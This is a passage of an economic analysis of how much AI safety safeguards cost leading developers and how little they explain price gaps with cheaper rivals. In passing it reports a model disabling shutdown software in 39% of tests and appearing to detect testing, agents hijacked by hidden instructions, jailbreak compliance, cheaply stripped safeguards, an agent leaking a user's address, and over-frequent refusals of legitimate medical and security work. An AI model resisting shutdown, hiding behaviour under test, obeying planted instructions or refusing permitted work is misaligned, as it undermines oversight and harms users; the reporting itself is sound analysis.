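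In February 2025, Amodei delayed the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a much shorter time, almost a week, because Anthropic's safety team worried that the model might help people make biological weapons. Tests during the delay showed that it was less capable than the team had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that he called the decision painful because of the pressure from competitors. Anthropic's sales averaged $6.4 million a day in the first half of that year. At that rate, a one-week delay to a model that added 10% to sales would have cost $4.5 million in sales and only about $0.5 million in gross profit. Amodei had more than a week's sales at risk, though, because he was also closing a multibillion-dollar investment round at the time.

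### What a follower gains by not waiting

A follower that never delays for safety gets to market sooner, but that doesn't let it charge much less. If a new model would add 10% to a leader's sales, delaying it by 30 days loses 0.8% of a year's sales. If the leader's fixed safeguard costs were 5% of revenue, spreading them over fewer sales would raise that share to 5.04%.

Waiting also costs less for a company with thin margins, the reverse of the pattern for classifiers. A 30-day delay loses gross profit equal to 0.7% of annual revenue at an 85% margin, but 0.1% at a 12% margin. A low-margin follower, which would gain the most from skipping classifiers, would therefore lose the least immediate profit by testing for another month, unless it needs the new model to keep its customers.

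A leader the size of Anthropic in early 2026 would lose $115 million, or 0.35% of annualized revenue, from one 30-day delay a year if it later recovered half of the lost sales. A four-month delay like that of Mythos would cost it $920 million, or 2.8%, if it recovered none of the sales and safeguards were the only cause of the delay. The lower figure is more typical of a single planned delay. Neither figure includes the loss of customers who leave for good, which is harder to price.

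A follower could also lose time by skipping safeguards. OpenAI's August pauses and Anthropic's summer pause both followed incidents with their own agents, and KTVU lists similar break-ins by Google's and Meta's models. Suppose a company with Anthropic's first-half revenue saves $230 million by launching 30 days early. A forced 18-day shutdown of all its models would cost about $1.4 billion in gross profit, so the early launch would lose money on average if it raised the chance of such a shutdown by more than 17 percentage points. A shutdown might affect less of the company's revenue, since the Fable 5 order covered only two models. If it stopped only 30% of revenue, the early launch would lose money on average only if it raised the chance by more than 56 points.

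## Do safeguards lose customers or win them?

Safeguards probably lost Anthropic more sales than they won in the summer of 2026, a net loss of perhaps 1% to 4% of revenue. By the end of the year the company had relaxed or redesigned the rules that customers disliked most, and gains and losses may now roughly cancel out. Both estimates rest on assumptions, because a company's accounts don't record lost sales.

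### Refusals and interrupted sessions

False refusals annoyed customers enough for Anthropic to advertise a reduction. When it launched Fable 5.1 at the start of September, it said the model would intervene 85% less on medical and biology questions. Axios reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. An intervention can be a refusal or a more restricted response.

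Anthropic didn't give a starting level for these reductions. A drug company would care a lot about a fall from 10% of sessions to 1.5% but would barely notice one from 0.1% to 0.015%. The figures also don't show whether the safeguards got better at recognising harmless requests or just became more lenient.

Interruptions do the most damage to agents that work for hours. Suppose safeguards stop 5% of sessions at a random point and the customer has to restart them. Each interruption wastes half a session on average, so the customer pays about 2.6% more per finished session. With 60% fewer interruptions, the extra cost falls to 1%. For this customer, the safeguard has the same effect as a small price rise. OpenAI warned of the same problem, saying that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it.

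Anthropic's classifiers refuse very few ordinary requests, so most of the lost business probably comes from a few industries. Suppose customers in biology and medicine bring in 5% of revenue, security customers another 5%, and interventions drive away a tenth of each group's spending. Anthropic would then lose 1% of its revenue, or $170 million in a quarter like its third. If lost spending fell in proportion to the drop in interventions with Fable 5.1, the loss would be about 0.3%, or $47 million.

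### The data-retention rule

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it began keeping all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days to check for misuse. Some businesses had negotiated zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. The new rule overrode those agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

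Anthropic told customers that the rule changed nothing for organisations without a zero-retention agreement. Those with one could keep using older models on the old terms. However, Anthropic didn't offer zero retention in any workspace with access to the new models, so a company that wanted both had to use separate workspaces.

Business customers still disliked Anthropic's data retention policy after the company exempted its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic listed the policy as a risk to its success, particularly if rivals offered zero retention, and OpenAI announced its own version in August. Less than a month later, Anthropic promised a replacement and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the replacement was ready, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier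 Safeguards with our customers*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the changes to retention and price the big win for customers.

Anthropic began rolling out an early version of the replacement in late November. Customers still have to keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can do so on their own servers. Anthropic runs occasional 15-minute checks for signs of cyberattacks. If its software finds a problem, the software alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't see the data.

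The rule might have cost Anthropic about $230 million in the third quarter, or 1.3% of that quarter's revenue. This rough estimate uses PitchBook (2026), which estimated in June that business customers provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue. It assumes that a quarter of that business revenue came from customers with zero-retention agreements, and that Fable 5 would have raised their spending by 10%. On those assumptions, the rule cost 2% of revenue while it lasted, and it applied for two of the quarter's three months.

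That $230 million would explain very little of Anthropic's slowdown. Revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters but only 47% between the second and third. Had it kept growing at 144%, third-quarter revenue would have been $11.3 billion higher, and $230 million is 2% of that. thezvi lists retention among several likely reasons for the slowdown, along with unpopular versions of Opus, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip.

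Customers who left over retention also didn't have to switch to a company with weak safeguards. OpenAI's version still scans for misuse, either on the customer's servers or on encrypted data that OpenAI says its staff can't read. So the rule probably moved more business from one leader to another than from leaders to cheap followers.

### Customers who break the rules

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates, and expects their share of revenue to fall as enforcement improves. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) puts the revenue from them at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. The violations include unauthorised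 resale and use in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, such as Russia. Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, and many Russian account holders lost access in October.

The 5% to 7% counts everything these customers paid, so it is the most Anthropic would have lost by turning them all away from the start, not the actual loss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't mean all of this business is projected to disappear, and that the filing doesn't estimate how much revenue future enforcement might affect.

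Several things would make the loss smaller. People who bought through an unauthorised reseller may be able to buy directly, and some customers will change their behaviour to keep their accounts. If only half the revenue disappeared, the loss over nine months would be $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. While demand exceeds capacity, Anthropic could also sell the freed computing power to someone else and lose almost nothing. But the estimate leaves out violators Anthropic hasn't found, so stricter enforcement could put more revenue at risk.

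Much of this enforcement has little to do with preventing harm. Rules against resale, for example, protect Anthropic's prices. If a quarter of the affected revenue came from customers whose use was dangerous, and Anthropic lost all of that quarter, safeguards would cost 1.25% to 1.75% of its total revenue.

Losing customers would reduce profits more if demand weakened. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that Anthropic's cloud commitments could shrink its margins in a slowdown, because its customers can leave at any time. Each dollar of lost sales could then reduce its profit by nearly a dollar instead of 85 cents.

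### Does the market reward safety?

Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward its spending on safety. That reward can be small if margins are high. A company with an 85% gross margin that spends 3% of its revenue on safeguards recovers the cost if they raise sales by 3.5%. A follower with a 12% margin would need 25% more sales to recover the same cost.

Anthropic's market share is weak evidence that safeguards win customers. The investment site inter.capital says Claude has between 42% and 54% of corporate coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. It also says published safety research and unusual governance have made Anthropic the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare. The coding shares match surveys by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Even if accurate, the shares don't show why customers chose Claude. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines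 to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. OpenAI also pays for safeguards, so comparing the two companies can't show what a developer would lose by skipping them.

Changes in Anthropic's growth suggest that quality influences customers more than a reputation for safety does. Growth slowed in the third quarter although the company's safety reputation hadn't obviously worsened. thezvi expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter because Opus 5.5 was better than its rivals.

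Regulated businesses should be the customers most willing to pay for safety, and the dispute over data retention was a useful test of this. Anthropic asked them to give up some privacy so that it could catch misuse. Enough of them objected that Anthropic redesigned the system, working with more than 100 customers from industries including financial services, healthcare, law and the public sector. These businesses wanted a supplier that protected their data, which is different from wanting one that stops other people from building weapons.

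Advice to buyers shows a similar priority. After Anthropic gave way on data retention, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advised businesses to ask who can read their content, who controls the encryption keys and which jurisdictions can reach the data. A supplier can give good answers to all three without screening for biological weapons. Forrester also warned that customers don't control Anthropic's guardrails and still need their own, so buying from a careful developer doesn't spare them that expense.

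Surveys of corporate buyers can show that buyers reject suppliers below some minimum standard of safety, but not that a buyer would pay 3% more for a supplier well above it. To show that, a survey has to include a specific choice between price and protection.

Insurers could reward safeguards more directly by charging businesses less for using a well-guarded model. The discount would show how much the safeguards were worth to the insurer. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. A blanket exclusion gives a business no reason to choose the more careful developer. Specialist insurers that inspect AI systems before covering them could provide a reason, although they would also look at how the business uses the model.

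Consumers seem to care even less, at least when they choose an app. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ten chatbots. Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, and the only one that actively tried to talk users out of them, according to The New Republic (2026). But in September Meta's Muse agent reached the top of Apple's App Store within days of its launch. Muse reportedly accepted a low offer for something a user was selling and gave the buyer the user's home address without telling the user.

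Even so, a good reputation among consumers may bring in business customers later. Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they persuade their employers to adopt Claude. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of these users chose Claude because of its safeguards.

### What weak safeguards have cost their sellers

A missing safeguard can quickly lead to official action, as it did with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January 2026 users of the social network X used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot for two to three weeks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened another, which could lead to a fine of up to 6%, and California's attorney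 general began an inquiry.

These maximum fines are large compared with the cost of safeguards. If a company saved 3% of revenue each year by skipping safeguards, it would lose money on average only if the yearly chance of a 10% fine exceeded 30%. If a single scandal brought both maximum fines, the threshold would fall to 19%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking other parts of the same law.

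Temporary blocks in a few countries cost much less. If Indonesia and Malaysia together provided 2% of a company's revenue, a three-week block in both would cost about 0.1% of its annual revenue.

Lawsuits may cost more in the long run. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. In January 2026 Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits for undisclosed amounts. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations, giving up part of its audience. A $10 million payment would equal 0.08% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and 100 such payments would equal 7.7%.

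OpenAI spends heavily on other safeguards, so a large safety budget doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit over a particular gap. Large companies can also attract political attention before a court or regulator finds any fault. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta after Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Even Anthropic received a formal demand from the Federal Trade Commission in October 2026 for information on safety, security, privacy and consumer protection.

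The harms in the Grok case and the lawsuits are also different from the ones that leaders spend the most to prevent. A filter for sexual images or a rule about self-harm doesn't stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. A follower could therefore add basic consumer protections, avoid most of these penalties and still skip expensive research on more capable models. If the follower publishes its model's parameters, other companies can run the model and take on some of the legal risk.

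### Bans over data and nationality

Most of the government action against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap open-weight models, was over data protection or national security rather than AI safeguards. Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot in January 2025 because it wasn't satisfied with the company's answers about personal data. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, also over data. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices for national security reasons.

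Better refusals wouldn't have prevented any of these bans, so weak safeguards didn't cause the lost sales. The bans also affected DeepSeek's own service more than its models, because a business can run the published models on its own machines or through a local cloud company without sending any data to China.

Restrictions on use can also lose customers. Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, during the resulting dispute, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" as a result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

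The Pentagon contract in dispute was worth up to $200 million, or 0.6% of Anthropic's annualised first-half revenue. Anthropic could also lose business from contractors and other agencies, but its refusal attracted customers too. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store. This is some of the best evidence that a public stand on principle can win users, although many may have been reacting to the politics rather than the safeguards.

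The June export order on Fable 5, which involved both safety and nationality, may have reduced Anthropic's sales even after it ended. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that foreign customers would turn to suppliers in their own countries, though it noted that Europe had no real alternative.

### The net effect, by type of customer

The table adds up Anthropic's illustrative losses as a share of revenue. It leaves out the federal ban, whose wider effects are too uncertain to estimate.

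| Cause of lost sales | Summer 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals and interruptions | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Data-retention rule | 1.3% | About zero |
| Enforcement against dangerous use | 1.25–1.75% | 1.25–1.75% |
| **Total** | **3.6–4.1%** | **1.5–2.0%** |

The gains are harder to estimate. If safety decided where up to 3% of business spending went, it would bring in up to 2.4% of Anthropic's revenue. The net effect would be a loss of 1.2% to 4.1% in the summer, and between a 2.0% loss and a 0.9% gain at the end of the year. To break even at the end of the year, safety would have to bring in one of every 40 to 50 dollars Anthropic earns from businesses. That seems plausible, but the evidence from customers' behaviour doesn't establish it.

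Avoided penalties would add to the gain. Removing a 5% yearly chance of a fine of 10% of revenue is worth 0.5% on average, which could turn a small loss into a small gain. A company that sells mainly to consumers probably benefits more from this than one that sells coding tools to businesses.

| Type of customer | Likely effect of strong safeguards on sales |
|---|---|
| Banks, hospitals and law firms | Small gain if their data stays private, loss if it doesn't |
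| Security and life-science companies | Loss, because harmless work resembles misuse |
| Ordinary software teams | Close to zero, because they seldom trigger safeguards and choose mainly on quality |
| Consumers | Close to zero, apart from public disputes and scandals |
| Governments | Gain or loss, depending on which uses the developer forbids |
| Unauthorised resellers and users in excluded countries | Loss of most of their business |

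The customers a follower with weak safeguards would be most likely to win are security companies, resellers and users in excluded countries. It might not need to undercut the leaders' prices, because many of these customers are looking for any supplier that will serve them.

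## How much would a follower save, and how does that compare with the price gap?

A follower that skipped every safeguard it could drop without losing customers would save about 1.5% to 3.6% of a leader's price. That is roughly 30 to 70 cents of the $20 price of a million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5. Several followers charge at least $15 less for the same number of tokens, so the saving accounts for only a few percent of the price gap. It matters much more to sellers with thin margins or small revenues.

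### Adding up the costs

The table shows the estimates from earlier sections as shares of Anthropic's annualized first-half revenue of $32.6 billion. It uses the narrow count, which excludes work that customers would demand anyway.

| Item | Kind of cost | Low | High | Can a follower avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and evaluations | Fixed | 0.02% | 0.45% | Mostly, unless a law requires them |
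| Safety staff and research | Fixed | 1.3% | 2.4% | Yes, by waiting for leaders to publish |
| Classifiers | Marginal | 0.15% | 0.7% | Yes, unless customers or hosts insist on screening |
| **Total that could lower the price** | | **1.5%** | **3.6%** | |
| Delayed launches | Forgone profit | 0.35% | 2.8% | Yes |
| Customers lost, minus customers won | Forgone revenue | 0.9% gain | 2.0% loss | Partly, by serving customers whom leaders turn away |

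The total is $0.48 billion to $1.18 billion a year. Safety staff and research make up at least two thirds of it, and that item depends on the assumption that a commercial product needs half of the work. If a follower could drop all of that work, the total would be 2.8% to 6.0%. The total counts some pay twice, because permanent safety staff do part of the testing.

Delays and lost customers stay out of the total because avoiding them barely changes the cost of a request.

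### Prices beside capability

List prices mean little without some measure of what each model can do. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, publishes scores for general use and for building web pages, each on its own scale. Most prices and scores in the table come from the 30 November edition of *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家. Figures for models missing from that edition come from the 16 November edition. Prices are per million tokens.

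| Model | Developer | Input | Output | General score | Web score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 | 1502 | 1822 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 | 1507 | 1820 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 | – | 1755 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 | 1497 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 | 1497 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $3.00 | $15.00 | 1488 | 1658 |
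| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | $2.00 | $10.00 | 1483 | 1683 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | $1.50 | $4.50 | – | 1752 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 | 1482 | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | $1.36 | $4.18 | – | – |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Xiaomi | $0.43 | $0.87 | – | 1625 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 | – | 1659 |

Mistral Large 4 has no score here because the site lists only the top ten models and the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek's prices are for off-peak hours. They double at peak times, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026).

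By the usual formula for such scores, a 25-point lead means voters prefer Opus 5.5 to GLM-5.3 about 54% of the time. Opus 5.5's 161-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on web pages means they prefer it about 72% of the time. These votes measure taste, and two models that people like equally in a short exchange may differ a lot on hard tasks.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, found a wider performance gap in October. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on its index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the follower had no price edge over the leader's better model.

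Some leaders charge less than followers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 are cheaper than GLM-5.3 and have higher general scores, although Google pays to screen Gemini's traffic for misuse. Meta also released a model for simple repetitive tasks at $0.10 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is a third less than DeepSeek's off-peak price.

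The closest match in the other direction is between GPT-6.2 Sol and Qwen4-Max. Their web scores differ by only three points, well within the margin of error, but Qwen's output costs $5.50 less. If OpenAI's safeguards made up the same share of its price as Anthropic's do, they would account for 15 to 36 cents of that difference, or 3% to 7%.

Prices per token can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, compared the cost of whole tasks and found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* noted that this cost comparison covered only DeepSeek's large V3.1 and OpenAI's much smaller GPT-5-mini.

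By April 2026, DeepSeek had gained the price advantage. Its V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of CAISI's seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. A fixed saving from weaker safeguards can't explain why DeepSeek was more expensive one year and usually cheaper the next.

### Twenty dollars of output

Anthropic spends about 15% of its revenue on serving customers, so at the company average, output that sells for $20 costs about $3 to produce. Classifiers that raise serving costs by 5% add $0.15. Mistral Large 4 costs $4.18 for the same number of tokens, which is $15.82 less, and the classifiers account for just under 1% of that gap. All the safeguards in the narrow count account for about 2% to 5% of it, and those in the broad count for about 8% at most.

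The company average probably understates the cost of output, because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to write its answer one token at a time, which ties up the machines for longer. If serving took 40% of the output price instead of 15%, it would cost $8, and a 5% overhead would be $0.40, still only 2.5% of the price gap.

Long agent sessions give a similar result. An agent rereads the same files many times, and developers charge less for text they have already stored. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million stored tokens for V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 for the same number, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A session with 10 million stored tokens, 500,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $10.00 with Fable 5.2 and about 17 cents with V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices. If safeguards make up 3.6% of Fable's price, they would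 account for 36 cents of the $9.83 difference.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, and TecAdmin lists both at the same price, $8 for input and $40 for output. This is a more direct test of whether removing safeguards lowers prices, but it is weak evidence about costs, since Anthropic sells Mythos only to organisations it has checked and may want to keep its prices simple.

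### Where the rest of the gap comes from

Margins alone could explain the price difference between Opus 5.5 and Mistral Large 4. A seller with the same $3 serving cost could charge $4.18 and have a gross margin of 28%. But it would have only $1.18 left for research, staff and sales, compared with about $17 at Anthropic.

Anthropic spends most of that $17. Partner fees and marketing took about $3.80 of each $20 in the first half of 2026, based on margins calculated by Tom's Hardware. Computation for training, research and internal use took at least another $7.30. The remaining $6 or so didn't quite cover staff and other expenses, so Anthropic had an operating loss, which The Indian Express reported as $693 million for the half-year.

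A follower can skip some of this research by reading leaders' papers and copying the methods that worked, without repeating the failed experiments. If it avoided half of the research computation, it would save about $3.65 per $20 of a leader's sales, or five times the high estimate for the cost of safeguards.

A follower can also train on a leader's answers, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported jointly with the House select committee on China that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Some of these developers probably paid for the access. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) suggests that the customers who broke Anthropic's terms probably include other AI developers training on Claude's answers.

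Model design matters at least as much for the cheapest followers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. It also needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of a long text, so each machine can serve more customers at once.

Leaders keep the size of their models secret, but an example shows how much size could affect cost. Suppose a leader's model uses 320 billion parameters per token, 20 times as many as DeepSeek's, and costs $3 to serve per million output tokens. If cost fell in proportion to size, DeepSeek's would be $0.15, and its off-peak price of $0.60 would leave a gross margin of 75%. So DeepSeek doesn't necessarily lose money on each request, even though its price is 97% below that of Opus.

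The low prices may still depend on subsidies. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. The committee wants the United States to build cheap open-weight models, so it has some reason to stress unfair competition. Investors subsidize leaders too. According to figures that Cape Fear Advisors treats as reported, OpenAI had $34 billion of costs and $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025, or about $2.60 of costs for every dollar of revenue.

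Hardware and demand also affect what a seller can charge. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so cutting its price would bring in customers it has no machines for. DeepSeek has the same problem on a smaller scale, so it doubles its prices at peak hours. The increase is $0.60 per million output tokens, four times the cost of running classifiers on the same amount of output from Opus.

Other price changes are larger still. Google planned to raise the price of Gemini 4 Carbon from $10 to $20 per million output tokens at the end of November. *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the price of DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from $4.44 to $9.50 on 20 November. overfeed.news is an automated tracker, and some of its readings may be errors, because it also recorded another DeepSeek price rising tenfold and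 falling most of the way back within two days. If the V4 Pro figure is right, the increase was more than 30 times the $0.15 that classifiers add to Opus.

### Where the saving is large

The same $0.15 matters much more to a seller with a thin margin. If a company charges $4 for output that costs $3 to serve, dropping classifiers saves 3.75% of the price and raises gross profit by 15%. If its classifiers had the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 system, dropping them would save $0.71, or about 18% of the price.

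Companies that run other developers' open-weight models are the most likely to be in this position. They sell the same model as their rivals, so customers can easily compare prices. Tom's Hardware notes that such hosts have undercut DeepSeek's own service in the past. A 4% saving could determine which of two hosts is cheaper.

Screening also costs more relative to the cost of running the model when the model is efficient. A classifier with 4 billion parameters adds about 25% to the computation of a model that uses 16 billion parameters per token, if it checks everything. Suppose a million output tokens cost 45 cents to serve and sell for 60 cents. Checking all of them would add 11 cents, or 19% of the price. If a probe passed only 5.5% of the text to the classifier, the extra cost would be about 0.6 cents, or 1% of the price. A follower with a very cheap model therefore saves a lot by skipping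 the older method, in which a classifier checks everything, but very little by skipping the newest method, in which a probe decides what the classifier checks.

For fixed costs, the size of the company matters more than its margin. The table shows a safeguard programme that costs $50 million a year.

| Company | Revenue | Share taken by the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33 billion | 0.15% |
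| A medium-sized follower (illustrative) | $500 million | 10% |
| Z.ai, 2025 | $105 million | 48% |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the source for Z.ai's revenue, and it reports that this revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If revenue doubled again in 2026, the programme would cost 24% of that year's total. Even the low estimate for testing four models a year, $7.6 million, would have been 7% of the company's 2025 revenue.

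Z.ai could find the money more easily than a reader might think from these percentages. Investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, and $50 million is less than 0.1% of that. A young company that pays for its growth with investors' money can afford a safeguard programme that its sales couldn't support. But it would still have to spend less on something else, such as training its next model.

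### What followers pay anyway

Followers don't save the full cost of a leader's safeguards, because they have safeguards and legal duties of their own. In China, developers have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the authorities since August 2023 before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion. A technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, sets out what they should test:

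- The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. People check at least 1,000 of the answers, and at least 90% have to be acceptable.
- It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In tests on at least 300 of each, the model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.
- People check at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% of these have to be acceptable.

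This testing is cheap. It involves writing 3,000 questions and checking 1,600 answers and 4,000 training items, or 8,600 tasks in all. At ten minutes each and $30 an hour, they would cost $43,000. Ten rounds would cost $430,000, or 0.4% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Monitoring the service afterwards probably costs more. A hundred moderators paid $20,000 a year each would cost $2 million a year, or 1.9% of that revenue.

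The Chinese rules overlap only partly with the safeguards that leaders pay for. They cover political content, discrimination, commercial secrets and personal rights, but barely address the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. A Chinese follower can therefore skip the expensive research on severe risks, but must still pay for political screening that American companies don't need. The rules apply to public services in mainland China, so a foreign company that downloads the model can ignore them.

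Several followers, including Mistral, xAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), also made promises about severe risks when they signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In 2025 Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice, which calls for tests and documents on severe risks for the most powerful models. Mistral's price therefore probably already includes some of the cost of this work. The Future Society estimates that cost at €1.4 million per model. For two such models a year, it would come to about $3.2 million, or 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales.

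Z.ai delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay may have cost Z.ai very little. If customers could use the model through Z.ai's own service in the meantime, no other host could undercut Z.ai's price, and the delay may even have made money.

Outsiders pay for some safety testing of followers' models, as they do for leaders' models. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without money or free computing from DeepSeek. The model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, which suggests that DeepSeek pays for some safety training. But when warned of a coming shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly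 instructed to allow the shutdown. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave worse in normal use.

Hosts may also add safeguards that the developer left out. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, it ran its own red-teaming and turned on a content filter by default, though customers could turn it off. A business that buys a follower's model this way pays for some screening through the host's price, while one that runs the model on its own machines can skip the screening.

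### What CAISI found missing

CAISI's tests give the best public evidence of which safeguards Chinese developers skip. In its 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. Cybernews reports that attackers got agents running DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases, while agents running GPT-5 never did.

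Business customers would want the hijacking fixed, since it can expose their passwords, but few would leave over the answers to malicious requests.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak, and none of the publicly known attacks hijacked it. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai published no test results for hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. The company may have run such tests privately, so the lack of published results doesn't prove that it saved money by skipping them.

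CAISI's method may overstate the difference between the countries for ordinary customers. CAISI tested the American models as companies sell them, including any classifiers the developer used. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded parameters on its own machines, so the test left out any filters on Z.ai's service. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads the model, but it doesn't show how much Z.ai spends on screening its customers.

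CAISI is part of the US government, which is another reason to treat its findings with caution. The Commerce Secretary cited its 2025 report when declaring that "American AI dominates", and The Decoder thinks the agency probably has a political agenda. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and said the gap between the US and China was growing, while independent measurements showed it staying roughly constant. A later test is more convincing because Britain's AI Security Institute worked on it with CAISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the two institutes found Kimi K3 helped with hacking and its safeguards did nothing to prevent this.

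Kimi K3 also shows that weak safeguards have little to do with low prices. Its output costs $15 per million tokens, 50% more than GPT-6.2 Sol's and more than three times as much as GLM-5.3's. Moonshot may have saved money on safeguards, but it evidently didn't use the savings to undercut OpenAI.

Some of the safeguards missing from an open-weight model would have been cheap to add, but also easy to remove. Wang, Tu and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to make reasoning models much safer. But the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing. The developer also can't run a classifier on a copy that somebody else has downloaded, so it avoids the cost of screening that traffic, but it earns nothing from the traffic unless its licence requires payment.

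## Can savings of this size change who wins?

Dropping safeguards can decide which of two companies wins when both sell the same model at a thin margin. It barely shifts market share between leaders with high margins or between companies whose models differ in quality. Delays matter more to leaders than these savings, because releasing a new model months late can lose them far more business than a classifier costs.

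### Two views of a small saving

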